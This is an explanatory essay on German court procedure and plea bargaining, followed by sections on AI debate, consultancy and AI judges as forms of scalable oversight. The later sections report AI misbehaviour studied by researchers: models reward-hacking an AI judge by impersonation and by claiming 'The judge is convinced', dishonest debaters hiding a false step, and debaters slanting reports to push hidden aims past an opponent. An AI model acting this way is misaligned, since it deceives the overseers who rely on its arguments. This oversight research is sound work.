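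The judge's duty to stay neutral also limits the hints he or she may give. In 2003 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that a party could challenge for bias a judge who had suggested that the claim might be too old to enforce. A judge may help a party to complete a defence but should not supply a new one, though asking a tenant why the rent stopped could do either.

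### What the critics said

Langbein's article started a long argument. Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988, pleading in their subtitle for more details and fewer generalities. According to Bohlander's *The German Advantage Revisited* (1998), they disputed the accuracy of most of Langbein's arguments. Langbein answered in *Trashing the German Advantage* that he had wanted to start a serious discussion, and that Germany's success cast doubt on basic premises of American procedure.

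Gross (1987), in *The American Advantage*, accepted that German procedure was more efficient but gave reasons to prefer an inefficient one. He did not accept Langbein's argument that German courts were more accurate. Inefficiency can be useful, for instance if the expense of going to court discourages people from suing over trifles. But that expense also discourages people with good claims and little money, so this argument is a poor defence of a system in which the parties are unequal.

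Langbein's claim about unequal lawyers is plausible, because several things a good American trial lawyer does well are not the lawyer's job in Germany. But the claim rests on a description of the procedure. Nobody in the exchange measured how much a better lawyer improves a German party's chances, and without that measurement nobody can say how much of that advantage section 139 removes.

### How bargaining grew beside the duty to find the truth

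Criminal judges have a stronger duty than civil judges. They must find out the truth themselves, and may call witnesses whom neither side has named. In theory this leaves nothing to negotiate, since a confession is only one piece of evidence and the court must still decide whether to believe it. Langbein's admiring 1979 article about German criminal justice was called *Land Without Plea Bargaining*.

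By then, judges and lawyers were already making deals. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 19 March 2013* (2013) traces the practice to at least the 1970s. Typically the judge promised, often outside the courtroom, that the sentence would not exceed a certain limit if the defendant confessed, and the court then skipped most of the evidence. In 1982 the defence lawyer Hans-Joachim Weider described the practice under the pseudonym "Deal". The Constitutional Court attributed the practice to growing workloads, more complicated cases and state governments' failure to provide enough staff.

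A deal saves a judge a lot of work. The criminal law scholar Michael Hettinger contrasted written judgments of 80 to 100 pages after a contested trial with ones of two to four pages after a deal. Haasis (2022) cites an earlier survey in which 95.5% of those interviewed about economic-crime cases had experience of such deals, and adds that they are also common in ordinary trials that attract little attention.

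Defence lawyers can make a trial longer by filing evidence motions, which ask the court to hear a particular witness or read a particular document. The court may refuse only for reasons listed in the code, for example because the fact is irrelevant or already proved, and a wrongful refusal can lead to a successful appeal. The rule protects defendants from a judge who has made up his mind after reading the file, as judges did in some of the Mannheim experiments. It also gives a skilled lawyer bargaining power, because a busy judge may offer a lower sentence to avoid hearing twenty more witnesses. A reform in December 2019 made it easier for courts to reject motions meant only to cause delay.

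Judges can put pressure on the defence by naming two sentences, one with a confession and one without. Germans call the difference the *Sanktionsschere*, or "sanction scissors". The larger it is, the lower the risk of conviction at which confessing makes sense. Suppose a defendant wants only to minimise the expected time in prison. If confessing cuts the sentence by a quarter, it makes sense only when the chance of conviction is above 75%. If it halves the sentence, the threshold drops to 50%. If the judge promises a suspended sentence, a defendant who confesses avoids prison, so even a small risk of conviction is enough to justify confessing. An innocent person with a 30% risk would turn down the first two offers and accept the third. Real defendants also care about their record and reputation, but many dislike risk, which makes the offers more tempting.

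A Berlin judge made an offer of this kind to two men accused of two aggravated robberies. He told them that a contested trial could end in an acquittal or in at least three years' imprisonment for each robbery. If they confessed and made further evidence unnecessary, he said, the court might treat the robberies as minor cases and suspend the sentences. He gave them an 85-minute break and urged them to decide quickly. One later said that his own lawyer had warned him he might be arrested in the courtroom if he did not confess. Both men confessed by confirming the terms of the indictment, and the court heard no witnesses.

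### The 2009 law and the Constitutional Court

In 2009 the German parliament decided to regulate the deals. Section 257c of the Code of Criminal Procedure permits a negotiated judgment (*Verständigung*) under these conditions:

- The deal may cover the sentence and the conduct of the proceedings, but not the verdict itself.
- It should include a confession, and the court must still investigate the facts.
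- The court names an upper and a lower limit for the sentence, and the defendant and the prosecutor must both agree.
- If the court later finds that it overlooked something important and the promised range is no longer appropriate, the promise lapses and the court may not use the confession.
- The judge must explain this risk to the defendant before the deal.

Other provisions require the judge to report earlier talks in open court, record the deal and mention it in the written judgment. The defendant cannot waive the right to appeal. These rules are meant to make the bargaining visible to people who took no part in it.

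The Berlin defendant and three men convicted of fraud in Munich took their cases to the Constitutional Court. Bernd Schünemann, who had led the Mannheim experiments, represented one of the Munich men. The Court asked Karsten Altenhain, a law professor in Düsseldorf, to find out how judges were applying the new law. In 2012 he interviewed 190 judges, 68 prosecutors and 76 specialist defence lawyers in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state.

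The judges estimated that deals had ended 17.9% of criminal cases in the local courts, which try less serious crimes, and 23% in the regional courts. Slightly more than half thought that over half of all deals might break the rules, and 38.3% admitted that they did not always check whether a confession was credible. More than half of the defence lawyers described cases in which a client had probably confessed falsely to avoid a heavy sentence, according to The Local's *Plea bargains 'could warp German justice'* (2012).

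In March 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the decisions in all the cases before it but upheld the law for the time being. In the Munich cases, the judges had not warned the defendants that the promise might lapse. The Court called the result in the Berlin case prohibited "bargain justice", objecting to an empty confession that nobody had tested and to a far too large gap between the two sentences.

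The Federal Constitutional Court also banned all informal deals, meaning those outside the statutory rules. The ban included what the Court's press summary, *Legal regulation of plea bargaining is constitutional* (2013), calls "package solutions", in which prosecutors promise to drop other investigations. Judges had to test confessions in open court rather than only compare them with the case file. Prosecutors had to refuse illegal deals and appeal against judgments based on them. If practice did not improve, parliament would have to act.

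### What changed after the judgment

The government commissioned a much larger study, *Die Praxis der Verständigung im Strafprozess* (Altenhain, Jahn and Kinzig, 2020). It ran from 2018 to 2020 and combined 609 telephone interviews, 1,567 online questionnaires, an analysis of court files and a survey of chief prosecutors. The judges interviewed by telephone estimated that deals ended 12.2% of cases in local courts and 13.2% in regional courts. Defence lawyers put the figures at least twice as high. The judges' estimates are lower than those of 2012, but the earlier survey covered only one state, so the difference does not prove that deals had become rarer.

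The three professions also disagreed about how many deals broke the rules.

| Telephone interviews | Judges | Prosecutors | Specialist defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had made an informal deal in a local court | 55.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% |
| Had made one in a regional court | 22% | 33.1% | 70.1% |
| Average share of deals that were informal, local courts | 31.7% | 21.1% | 45.4% |
| Average share of deals that were informal, regional courts | 7.0% | 7.5% | 20.2% |

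Judges are responsible for obeying the rules, so they may be reluctant to admit breaking them. Defence lawyers have less reason to hide violations, though some may exaggerate. Even by the judges' own figures, nearly a third of deals in local courts were illegal several years after the Constitutional Court had banned such deals.

Checks on confessions were also weak. In local courts, 65.6% of judges said they always checked a confession made under a deal, compared with 91.5% in regional courts. Only about a fifth of the defence lawyers thought judges always did so. The most common check was to compare the confession with the file, which the Constitutional Court had said was not enough. In the court files that Altenhain and colleagues read, about half of the confessions merely confirmed the charge. The prosecutor writes the charge from the file, so comparing such a confession with the file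 reveals almost nothing about whether it is true, and would easily miss an investigative mistake of the kind made in Outreau.

About a third of the judges had at some point told a defendant what the sentence would be with and without a confession, with a gap larger than the usual discount for confessing. Nearly everyone interviewed had seen a defendant confess after such an offer, having previously denied the charge or stayed silent. Among the defence lawyers, 81.8% reported confessions of this kind that they believed were false. Their belief is not proof, since a guilty person might also give in to a good offer, and the study does not show how many false confessions there were. None of the 34 files that contained a deal mentioned an offer with two possible sentences, but the sample was small and judges had volunteered the case numbers, so it may have left out the worst cases.

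Prosecutors did little to stop illegal deals. Most who failed to police them faced no consequences, and 62.9% of the defence lawyers had noticed no change in prosecutors' behaviour since 2013. Deals are hard to police partly because everybody involved usually wants them. The judge and prosecutor save time, the defendant gets a promise, and nobody has much reason to appeal.

Section 257c still governs deals. *Die Verständigung im Strafverfahren* (Heinrich and Reinbacher, 2024), a worksheet for law students, treats them as a permanent part of practice. A later version (University of Würzburg, 2025) adds that a confession also becomes unusable if an appeal court departs from the deal. This protects defendants who appeal, but many never do. In 2018–20, 47.7% of local-court judges had seen someone waive an appeal after a deal, although the law forbids such waivers.

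### Who gains from a deal

Several findings fit the view that deals mainly reward defendants whose lawyers can threaten a long trial. The defence proposed 27 of the 34 deals in the files. Fraud, tax, drug and economic-crime cases, which can require a lot of evidence, produced many deals, while homicide cases produced few. Twenty-six percent of judges said that talks always or often covered giving up evidence or evidence motions. Judges usually gave lighter sentences in these deals because a confession shortened the trial, so a defendant facing months of hearings has more to offer than one accused of a simple theft with a single witness.

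However, anyone who confesses may receive some discount, and confessions can be valuable for other reasons, such as sparing the victim from testifying in sexual offence cases. Sentences after a deal were typically about a quarter lower than after a contested trial. The study did not compare the discounts that strong and weak lawyers obtained in similar cases, so it does not show how much of the difference is due to better lawyers. Researchers could find out from court files by recording the offence, the evidence, the lawyer's experience and the number of motions filed, though the comparison might still be distorted if good lawyers attract unusual cases.

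The clearest inequality is between defendants with a lawyer and those without one. Of the 128 local-court judges whom Altenhain and colleagues asked, 68 (53.1%) made no deals with defendants who had no lawyer. All the defendants in the 34 files had lawyers, usually ones they had chosen themselves. A judge may have a good reason to refuse a deal, since a defendant without a lawyer might not understand the offer or dare to reject it. But the defendant then has to confess without a binding promise or risk a full trial. Defendants in regional courts must have a lawyer, so this problem arises only in the local courts.

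Even defendants with lawyers seldom take part in plea talks. In surveys, 83% of local court judges and 88.5% of regional court judges said the defendant was rarely or never present at talks outside the trial. Most judges who had left a defendant out said the lawyer represented the client well enough. *Plea Bargaining in Germany after the Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* compares this to a return to the secret procedures used before the Enlightenment, and warns that the judge still holds the power.

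Negotiated sentences can be too lenient or too severe. A sixth of judges and a third of prosecutors said they had proposed or supported a sentence in a deal that they considered too lenient, and nearly two-fifths of defence lawyers said they had accepted one they considered too severe. Judges thought defendants benefited most from deals, whereas prosecutors and defence lawyers thought judges did.

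### When judges run short of time

The parties seem to regain influence when judges lack time. Informal deals are most common in the local courts, which have to get through far more cases. Almost all judges said a tight schedule did not affect how thoroughly they checked confessions, but two-fifths of prosecutors and three-fifths of defence lawyers thought it did. The University of Tübingen's *Deals vor Gericht* (2020), a press release on the study, treats the deals in local courts as a sign of understaffing. In a separate questionnaire, staff at the Federal Court of Justice and the federal prosecutor's office thought hiring more people would be the most effective way to reduce informal deals.

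Time pressure is probably only one cause of the informal deals. Local courts also try simpler cases and have long been less formal. Many judges complained that the rules on deals were impractical or confusing, and 35.6% of the judges blamed unclear law for their informal deals. Simpler rules might therefore help even without more judges.

Negotiation also restores a different kind of power from the one an advocate has in an adversarial trial. A German defence lawyer gains little by impressing the judge, who leads the questioning and has read the file. The lawyer's bargaining power comes from being able to take up the judge's time, while the judge has power over any defendant who fears the higher sentence. A rich defendant with a complicated fraud case may therefore be better placed to bargain than a poor one with a good defence. Civil judges face a milder temptation to save time, because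 after telling both parties their weak points they can use those points to press for a settlement and avoid hearing the witnesses. If the judge is too busy to ask why the rent stopped in December, the tenant may settle before anyone mentions the boiler.

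## Experiments in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge

In experiments with AI systems, researchers can have language models argue repeatedly about questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. They can't rerun a German trial with the lawyers swapped, and they seldom know for certain who should have won. The experiments are meant to show how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. But as in court, a judge who can't easily check the facts has to decide based on other people's arguments.

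### Debate and consultancy step by step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, either a person or another model. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction stories in four steps:

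1. The researchers pick a question with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot.
2. They assign each debater one of the answers and tell it to persuade the judge.
3. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen the earlier rounds. A tool marks the quotations that really appear in the story.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

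Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer the researchers assign. The assigned answer is right half the time. The judge questions the consultant between rounds and then decides. Some recent experiments use a third set-up, in which one model proposes an answer and another, the critic, supports or disputes it.

| Set-up | Who argues | Closest legal arrangement |
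|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models, each with an assigned answer | Two partisan lawyers before a largely passive judge |
| Consultancy | One model with an assigned answer | One partisan lawyer, whom the judge questions |
| Proposer and critic | One model defends its own answer, and another agrees or disagrees | A party and a court-appointed expert |

Consultancy resembles inquisitorial procedure in that the judge asks the questions, but the judge can question only a partisan who controls all the evidence. In the eviction case, this would be a hearing at which the landlord's lawyer appears and the tenant does not. If debate beats consultancy, two partisans are better than one, but a neutral examiner might be better than either.

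### When only the debaters can read the story

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate helped both people and AI judges considerably. The table shows how often they chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. A model wrote up to sixteen versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Greater persuasiveness made the AI judge less accurate when a single consultant argued for one answer, but more accurate when two debaters argued for opposing answers. In the debates, the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

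Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not see the text. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage also weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding and quoting the decisive line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the judge can see everything the debaters can, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge model directly.

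The debaters could choose which passages to quote, but the quotation tool kept them from passing off invented ones as genuine, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model. A court has no such tool for checking the caretaker's testimony.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction questions had no reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans with strong views on COVID-19. Half shared the scientific mainstream's beliefs and half were sceptical. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, both before and after a debate or a consultancy session.

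Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics improved under both methods, and debate's advantage of 4.7 percentage points among them could easily be due to chance.

The consultancy sessions also show how much an unopposed advocate can mislead a judge. When the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, that figure was 75%. Consultants persuaded judges more often when they argued for the right answer, but they also moved many judges to the wrong one, even though judges could question them. Rahman and colleagues found that judges who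 began with the right answer gave it up less often after debate than after consultancy, whether their initial confidence was low, moderate or high.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study on less familiar subjects, with questions on ten scientific and technological topics. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total. In each experiment, about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

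Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the question they had to answer. Among those who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had only about 90 and 80 people. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. Even after a debate, people did only modestly better than a coin toss. But the improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, and it agrees with the COVID-19 experiment.

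Combining several people's votes helped further. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group decisions went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer brought no further improvement, which gives some reason to doubt that deliberation helps juries.

AI judges gained much less. When given no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some models that the researchers told to hold a particular belief improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from about 50% to 60%.

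Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain from debate and could still be misled by it. This explanation also fits the hidden-story experiments. If it is right, debate would help in most courtrooms, where the judge starts out knowing nothing about the facts of the case, provided that someone on each side knows what to tell the judge.

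### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the requirement in ordinary debate that one model defend the wrong answer. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The judge could see the whole problem in both conditions, so the stronger models had no evidence that was hidden from it.

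The researchers scored the judge separately on how well it recognised correct and wrong solutions, then averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution itself or only summarised what others had said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked the solution, without a critic | With a critic |
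|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | No clear gain | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | No clear gain | 67% | 53% |

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges recognised more wrong solutions. A consultant made judges more willing to approve any solution, whereas the critic gave them specific reasons to doubt the bad ones, such as an input on which the program failed. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit in the programming tests.

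In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic to rely on. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent, these five pairings cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

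Elasky and colleagues call their critic "closer to a verifier than an advocate", and in a court it would be closer to an appointed expert. An opposing lawyer objects whatever the facts are, so the judge learns only from the content of the objection. An expert without a client could have agreed, so the expert's disagreement suggests a problem even before the judge considers the reasons for it. The arrangement also resembles the pairing of a partisan with a neutral in Lind and colleagues' 1973 experiment, since the proposer still argues for its own answer.

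The comparison is limited because the critic saw the same problem as the judge and did not have to find a witness or obtain a document. The main experiment also did not include a critic who had to disagree, so it shows that a critic who is free to agree or disagree is better than no critic, but not that it is better than an opponent. The critic also seems to have made the judge less careful in the two unsuccessful pairings, and an appointed engineer may have the same effect on a judge considering the boiler.

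Letting the models answer each other had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time. When the judge can check the problem, one independent opinion seems to be enough.

A right of reply may be more valuable where the judge is weak and the speakers have learned through training to exploit its weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments that trained models using an AI judge's decisions as the reward. A model that argued alone learned tricks such as impersonating others and announcing that "The judge is convinced". With a weak judge, letting the first speaker reply to its opponent raised accuracy almost to that of a stronger judge that heard one speech from each side.

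### When one debater is better than the other

Most of these experiments give both sides the same ability. Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of one model, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines it the same way. This design suits researchers who want to supervise a model by having it argue with itself, but it leaves out the inequality between the landlord's lawyer and the tenant.

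Khan and colleagues did hold a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths, which they used to rate them on the Elo scale from chess. If the debater with the right answer has a rating advantage of *g* points in that debate, the judge chooses the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

Most models earned a higher rating when they argued for the right answer. In an invented example, having the right answer is worth 100 rating points, and one debater is rated 200 points above the other.

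| Who defends the right answer | Advantage of the right answer | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal debaters | 100 points | 64% |
| The stronger debater | 300 points | 85% |
| The weaker debater | −100 points | 36% |

Swapping which of two unequal debaters argues for the correct answer changes the chance of a correct decision by 49 percentage points, which directly measures how persuadable the judge is. When the weaker debater has the right answer, the judge does worse than chance. Debate protects the weaker debater only if the advantage of arguing for the truth is greater than the difference in skill. The tournament suggests that this advantage is larger for strong debaters than for weak ones, which would hurt a tenant who has a good case but presents it poorly.

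A later tournament comes closer to a real test. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate each other on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with a weaker model as judge. Each model argued both sides against each opponent. Every pair of models was unevenly matched, and the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70% of its debates.

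The position being defended also mattered a great deal. Across the 24 judgments on each question, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, even though the models defending it changed. In consultancy the figure was 77.7%, so the judge's answer seems to have depended more on the advocate when there was no opponent. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own prior views explain much of this consistency. Firm views make a judge hard to persuade, which is good only if those views are right. These questions had no right answers, so the tournament measures how much the advocates' skill influenced the judge, but not whether the judge was accurate.

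When the models took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second in nearly every pairing. The second speaker could answer the first in each round and had the last word. This advantage is unrelated to the merits or to either side's ability, and having both models write at once removes it. Courts cannot easily do the same, although simultaneous written closing arguments would come close.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also studied unequal players, but the inequality was between the debaters and the judge. More capable judges decided more accurately on three of four sets of questions. The debaters' general ability made little difference, as one would expect if two equally strong debaters largely cancel each other out. From these trends, they estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseen system were rated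 400 points above its overseer. That is much better than the 9% to 14% they estimate for three other oversight games, but a judge in a debate would be right half the time by guessing. The estimate also goes beyond their data, because none of the models they tested were as much as 400 points apart.

### Arguments that a weaker opponent cannot answer

Equal ability does not always protect the honest side either. A dishonest debater can break a false conclusion into many small claims, only one of them false, and arrange them so that neither side knows which. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that the honest debater can then only guess where the mistake is. A landlord's accountant could do something similar with forty pages of heating records, and a tenant without an accountant would be even worse off than the honest debater.

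Theorists have tried to design rules under which this tactic fails. An earlier design, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply. That reply could depend on the dishonest strategy in a complicated way, so a less able opponent might never find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules under which each debater's best choice is to follow the procedure honestly and correctly, whatever the other does. If that held in practice, an honest debater would not need to outwit a cleverer opponent, though it would still need to be able to carry out its own part correctly. However, the procedure may need many human judgments to find one flawed claim. The paper proves that no procedure can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

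A skilled debater may have aims beyond winning a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater who has to prove that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this truthfully while choosing evidence that suggests poor maintenance was to blame, which nobody asked it to prove. In the paper's mathematical model, the debater reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly in the direction it prefers. An opponent cannot distinguish a small enough shift from ordinary error, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Over many rounds, however, the shifts can reveal a good deal about the side issue.

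The two debaters in this model have equal resources, so it does not show what happens when one is weaker, but it does describe something a skilled lawyer can do. The landlord's lawyer might accurately prove that the rent went unpaid, using documents chosen because they also make the tenant look unreliable. If the judge later has to decide whether to believe the tenant about the boiler, those documents will already have hurt her credibility.

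Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern across many statements as well as a single statement. Honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out, so the average of 100 statements can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single statement. The verifier has to do more work to check the longer record, and in the model, an opponent as capable as the debater has to notice the pattern and object.

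## AI as a neutral examiner or decision-maker

The AI critic that was free to agree worked much like a court-appointed expert. An AI system could also take over from the official who leads the inquiry, acting as a neutral examiner who questions the parties, checks their claims or reports findings to a decision-maker. It might also decide the case itself. Researchers have tested some of these three roles much more than others.

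| Role | In the tenant's case | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Asking why the rent stopped in December and following up the answer | Simulated trials in which AI systems also play the parties |
| Investigating and reporting | Obtaining the repair log and telling the judge what it shows | A proposal, with some theory about how people could check the report |
| Deciding | Ruling on the eviction after reading both sides' arguments | Several experiments on written cases, and one commercial arbitration service |

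The tenant's biggest difficulty is that nobody obtains the repair log, so an AI investigator would help her most. But the experiments on AI judges gave the models a finished set of facts and did not test whether they could find facts themselves.

### The case for a neutral AI examiner

The argument for such an examiner rests on four premises:

1. It has no side, because no client, fee or career depends on the result.
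2. It is able enough to see which facts matter and apply the law to them.
3. The stronger party cannot sway it by arguing better.
4. Other people can check its work and correct its mistakes.

If all four premises hold, the landlord's lawyer gains little from being the better advocate, and the examiner supplies the legal knowledge and questions that the tenant lacks. An AI examiner could also spend far longer on each case than an American benefits judge who holds 500 hearings a year. But the premises can fail separately. If a good lawyer could easily sway an impartial examiner, the side with the better lawyer would regain its advantage. An examiner that nobody could sway or check might make the same mistake for years.

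### Following the law when the facts are settled

Two experiments test the first premise and part of the second by giving AI models cases that judges had already decided. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal of a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the tribunal. The precedent, which was all that should have mattered, supported the conviction in half the versions and pointed towards reversal in the rest. The 31 American federal judges who had decided the same appeal gave the precedent little weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done, and most other models behaved similarly.

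The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute, in which a passenger hurt in a car accident sued the friend who was driving. The passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and similar losses. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers meant to be the state where both people lived. The 61 federal judges who took part chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

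Some of the judges' departures from the law may have been defensible. South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, and a long tradition in legal thought supports judges bending rules to avoid unjust results. A model that follows rules strictly would enforce the tenant's right to withhold rent, but it might also enforce the clause in her lease that requires written complaints.

Both experiments gave the models the facts, the relevant law and a written argument from each side. They show that models can apply a legal rule and disregard a party's character, as a neutral decision-maker should. But neither experiment paired a strong advocate with a weak one, so they did not test whether models can also disregard a lawyer's skill, which is a different kind of influence from a client's sympathetic character.

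### Controlling the questioning

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 recorded Chinese criminal trials, with AI systems playing the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and clerk. Three legal experts compared the real and simulated transcripts of each case, presented in random order, and chose the better one on each of 30 aspects. The table shows their choices on the aspects concerning the judge.

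| Aspect of the judge's work | AI better | No clear difference | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Neutrality and control of procedure | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Clear structure of questioning | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Impartial interventions in the debate | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Keeping cross-examination lawful | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The AI judge did least well at stopping improper questions and intervening impartially, both of which a weak party particularly needs. Even so, the experts preferred it to the human judge more often than the reverse. In one case, the real judge had a bailiff show the defendant his signed statement to confirm, and later ruled on whether the evidence was valid. The AI judge only asked the defendant whether he had signed voluntarily, and closed the evidence stage without a ruling. The simulated prosecutor also asked leading questions.

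These results probably overstate the AI judge's performance, because the experts compared fluent generated text with a transcript of people speaking. The AI judge also questioned an AI defendant, which had received the case materials and presumably answered clearly. A frightened tenant who talks about the cold and forgets to mention the caretaker would be harder to question.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the system's sentences with the real ones in 200 other cases. The system agreed with the court about whether to grant probation in 73% of cases after simulating a full trial, and in 50.5% without one. Hearing both sides therefore brought its decisions closer to the court's, although the court may sometimes have been wrong.

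### How far an advocate can sway an AI judge

The third premise matters most for unequal advocacy. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested it with 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, since competent lawyers could evidently decide these either way. These appeals had no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured persuadability but not accuracy.

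GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates, who were assigned to sides at random. Each advocate would therefore win about half the time before a judge unaffected by the advocates' skill.

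For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of times each advocate won and *n* is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the judge's persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. This is how far the better advocate's win rate lies above one half. A score of 0 means that the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

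Suttle and Lillis found that every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. For the pair with the widest gap, the more successful advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. The table compares five of the judges, and its last two columns show results from follow-up tests. One test reversed the order of the parties. The other gave the judge only an argument against the answer it had first reached alone.

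| Judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most unequal pair | Result changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the follow-up tests.)

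GPT-5-nano's other results suggest that its persuadability was low because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Reversing the order changed more than half of its decisions, and it usually gave way when presented with only one side. A judge that decided at random would also have low persuadability. The first three judges seldom gave way to a one-sided argument, so they seem to have reached their own conclusions. The better advocate still won about seven times in ten before these judges when the advocates were most unequal.

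Three of the twenty judges significantly favoured the party they read about first and five the party they read about second, although order should make no difference to a neutral judge. A court could reduce this problem by running the model twice, once in each order, and sending the case to a person if the answers differed.

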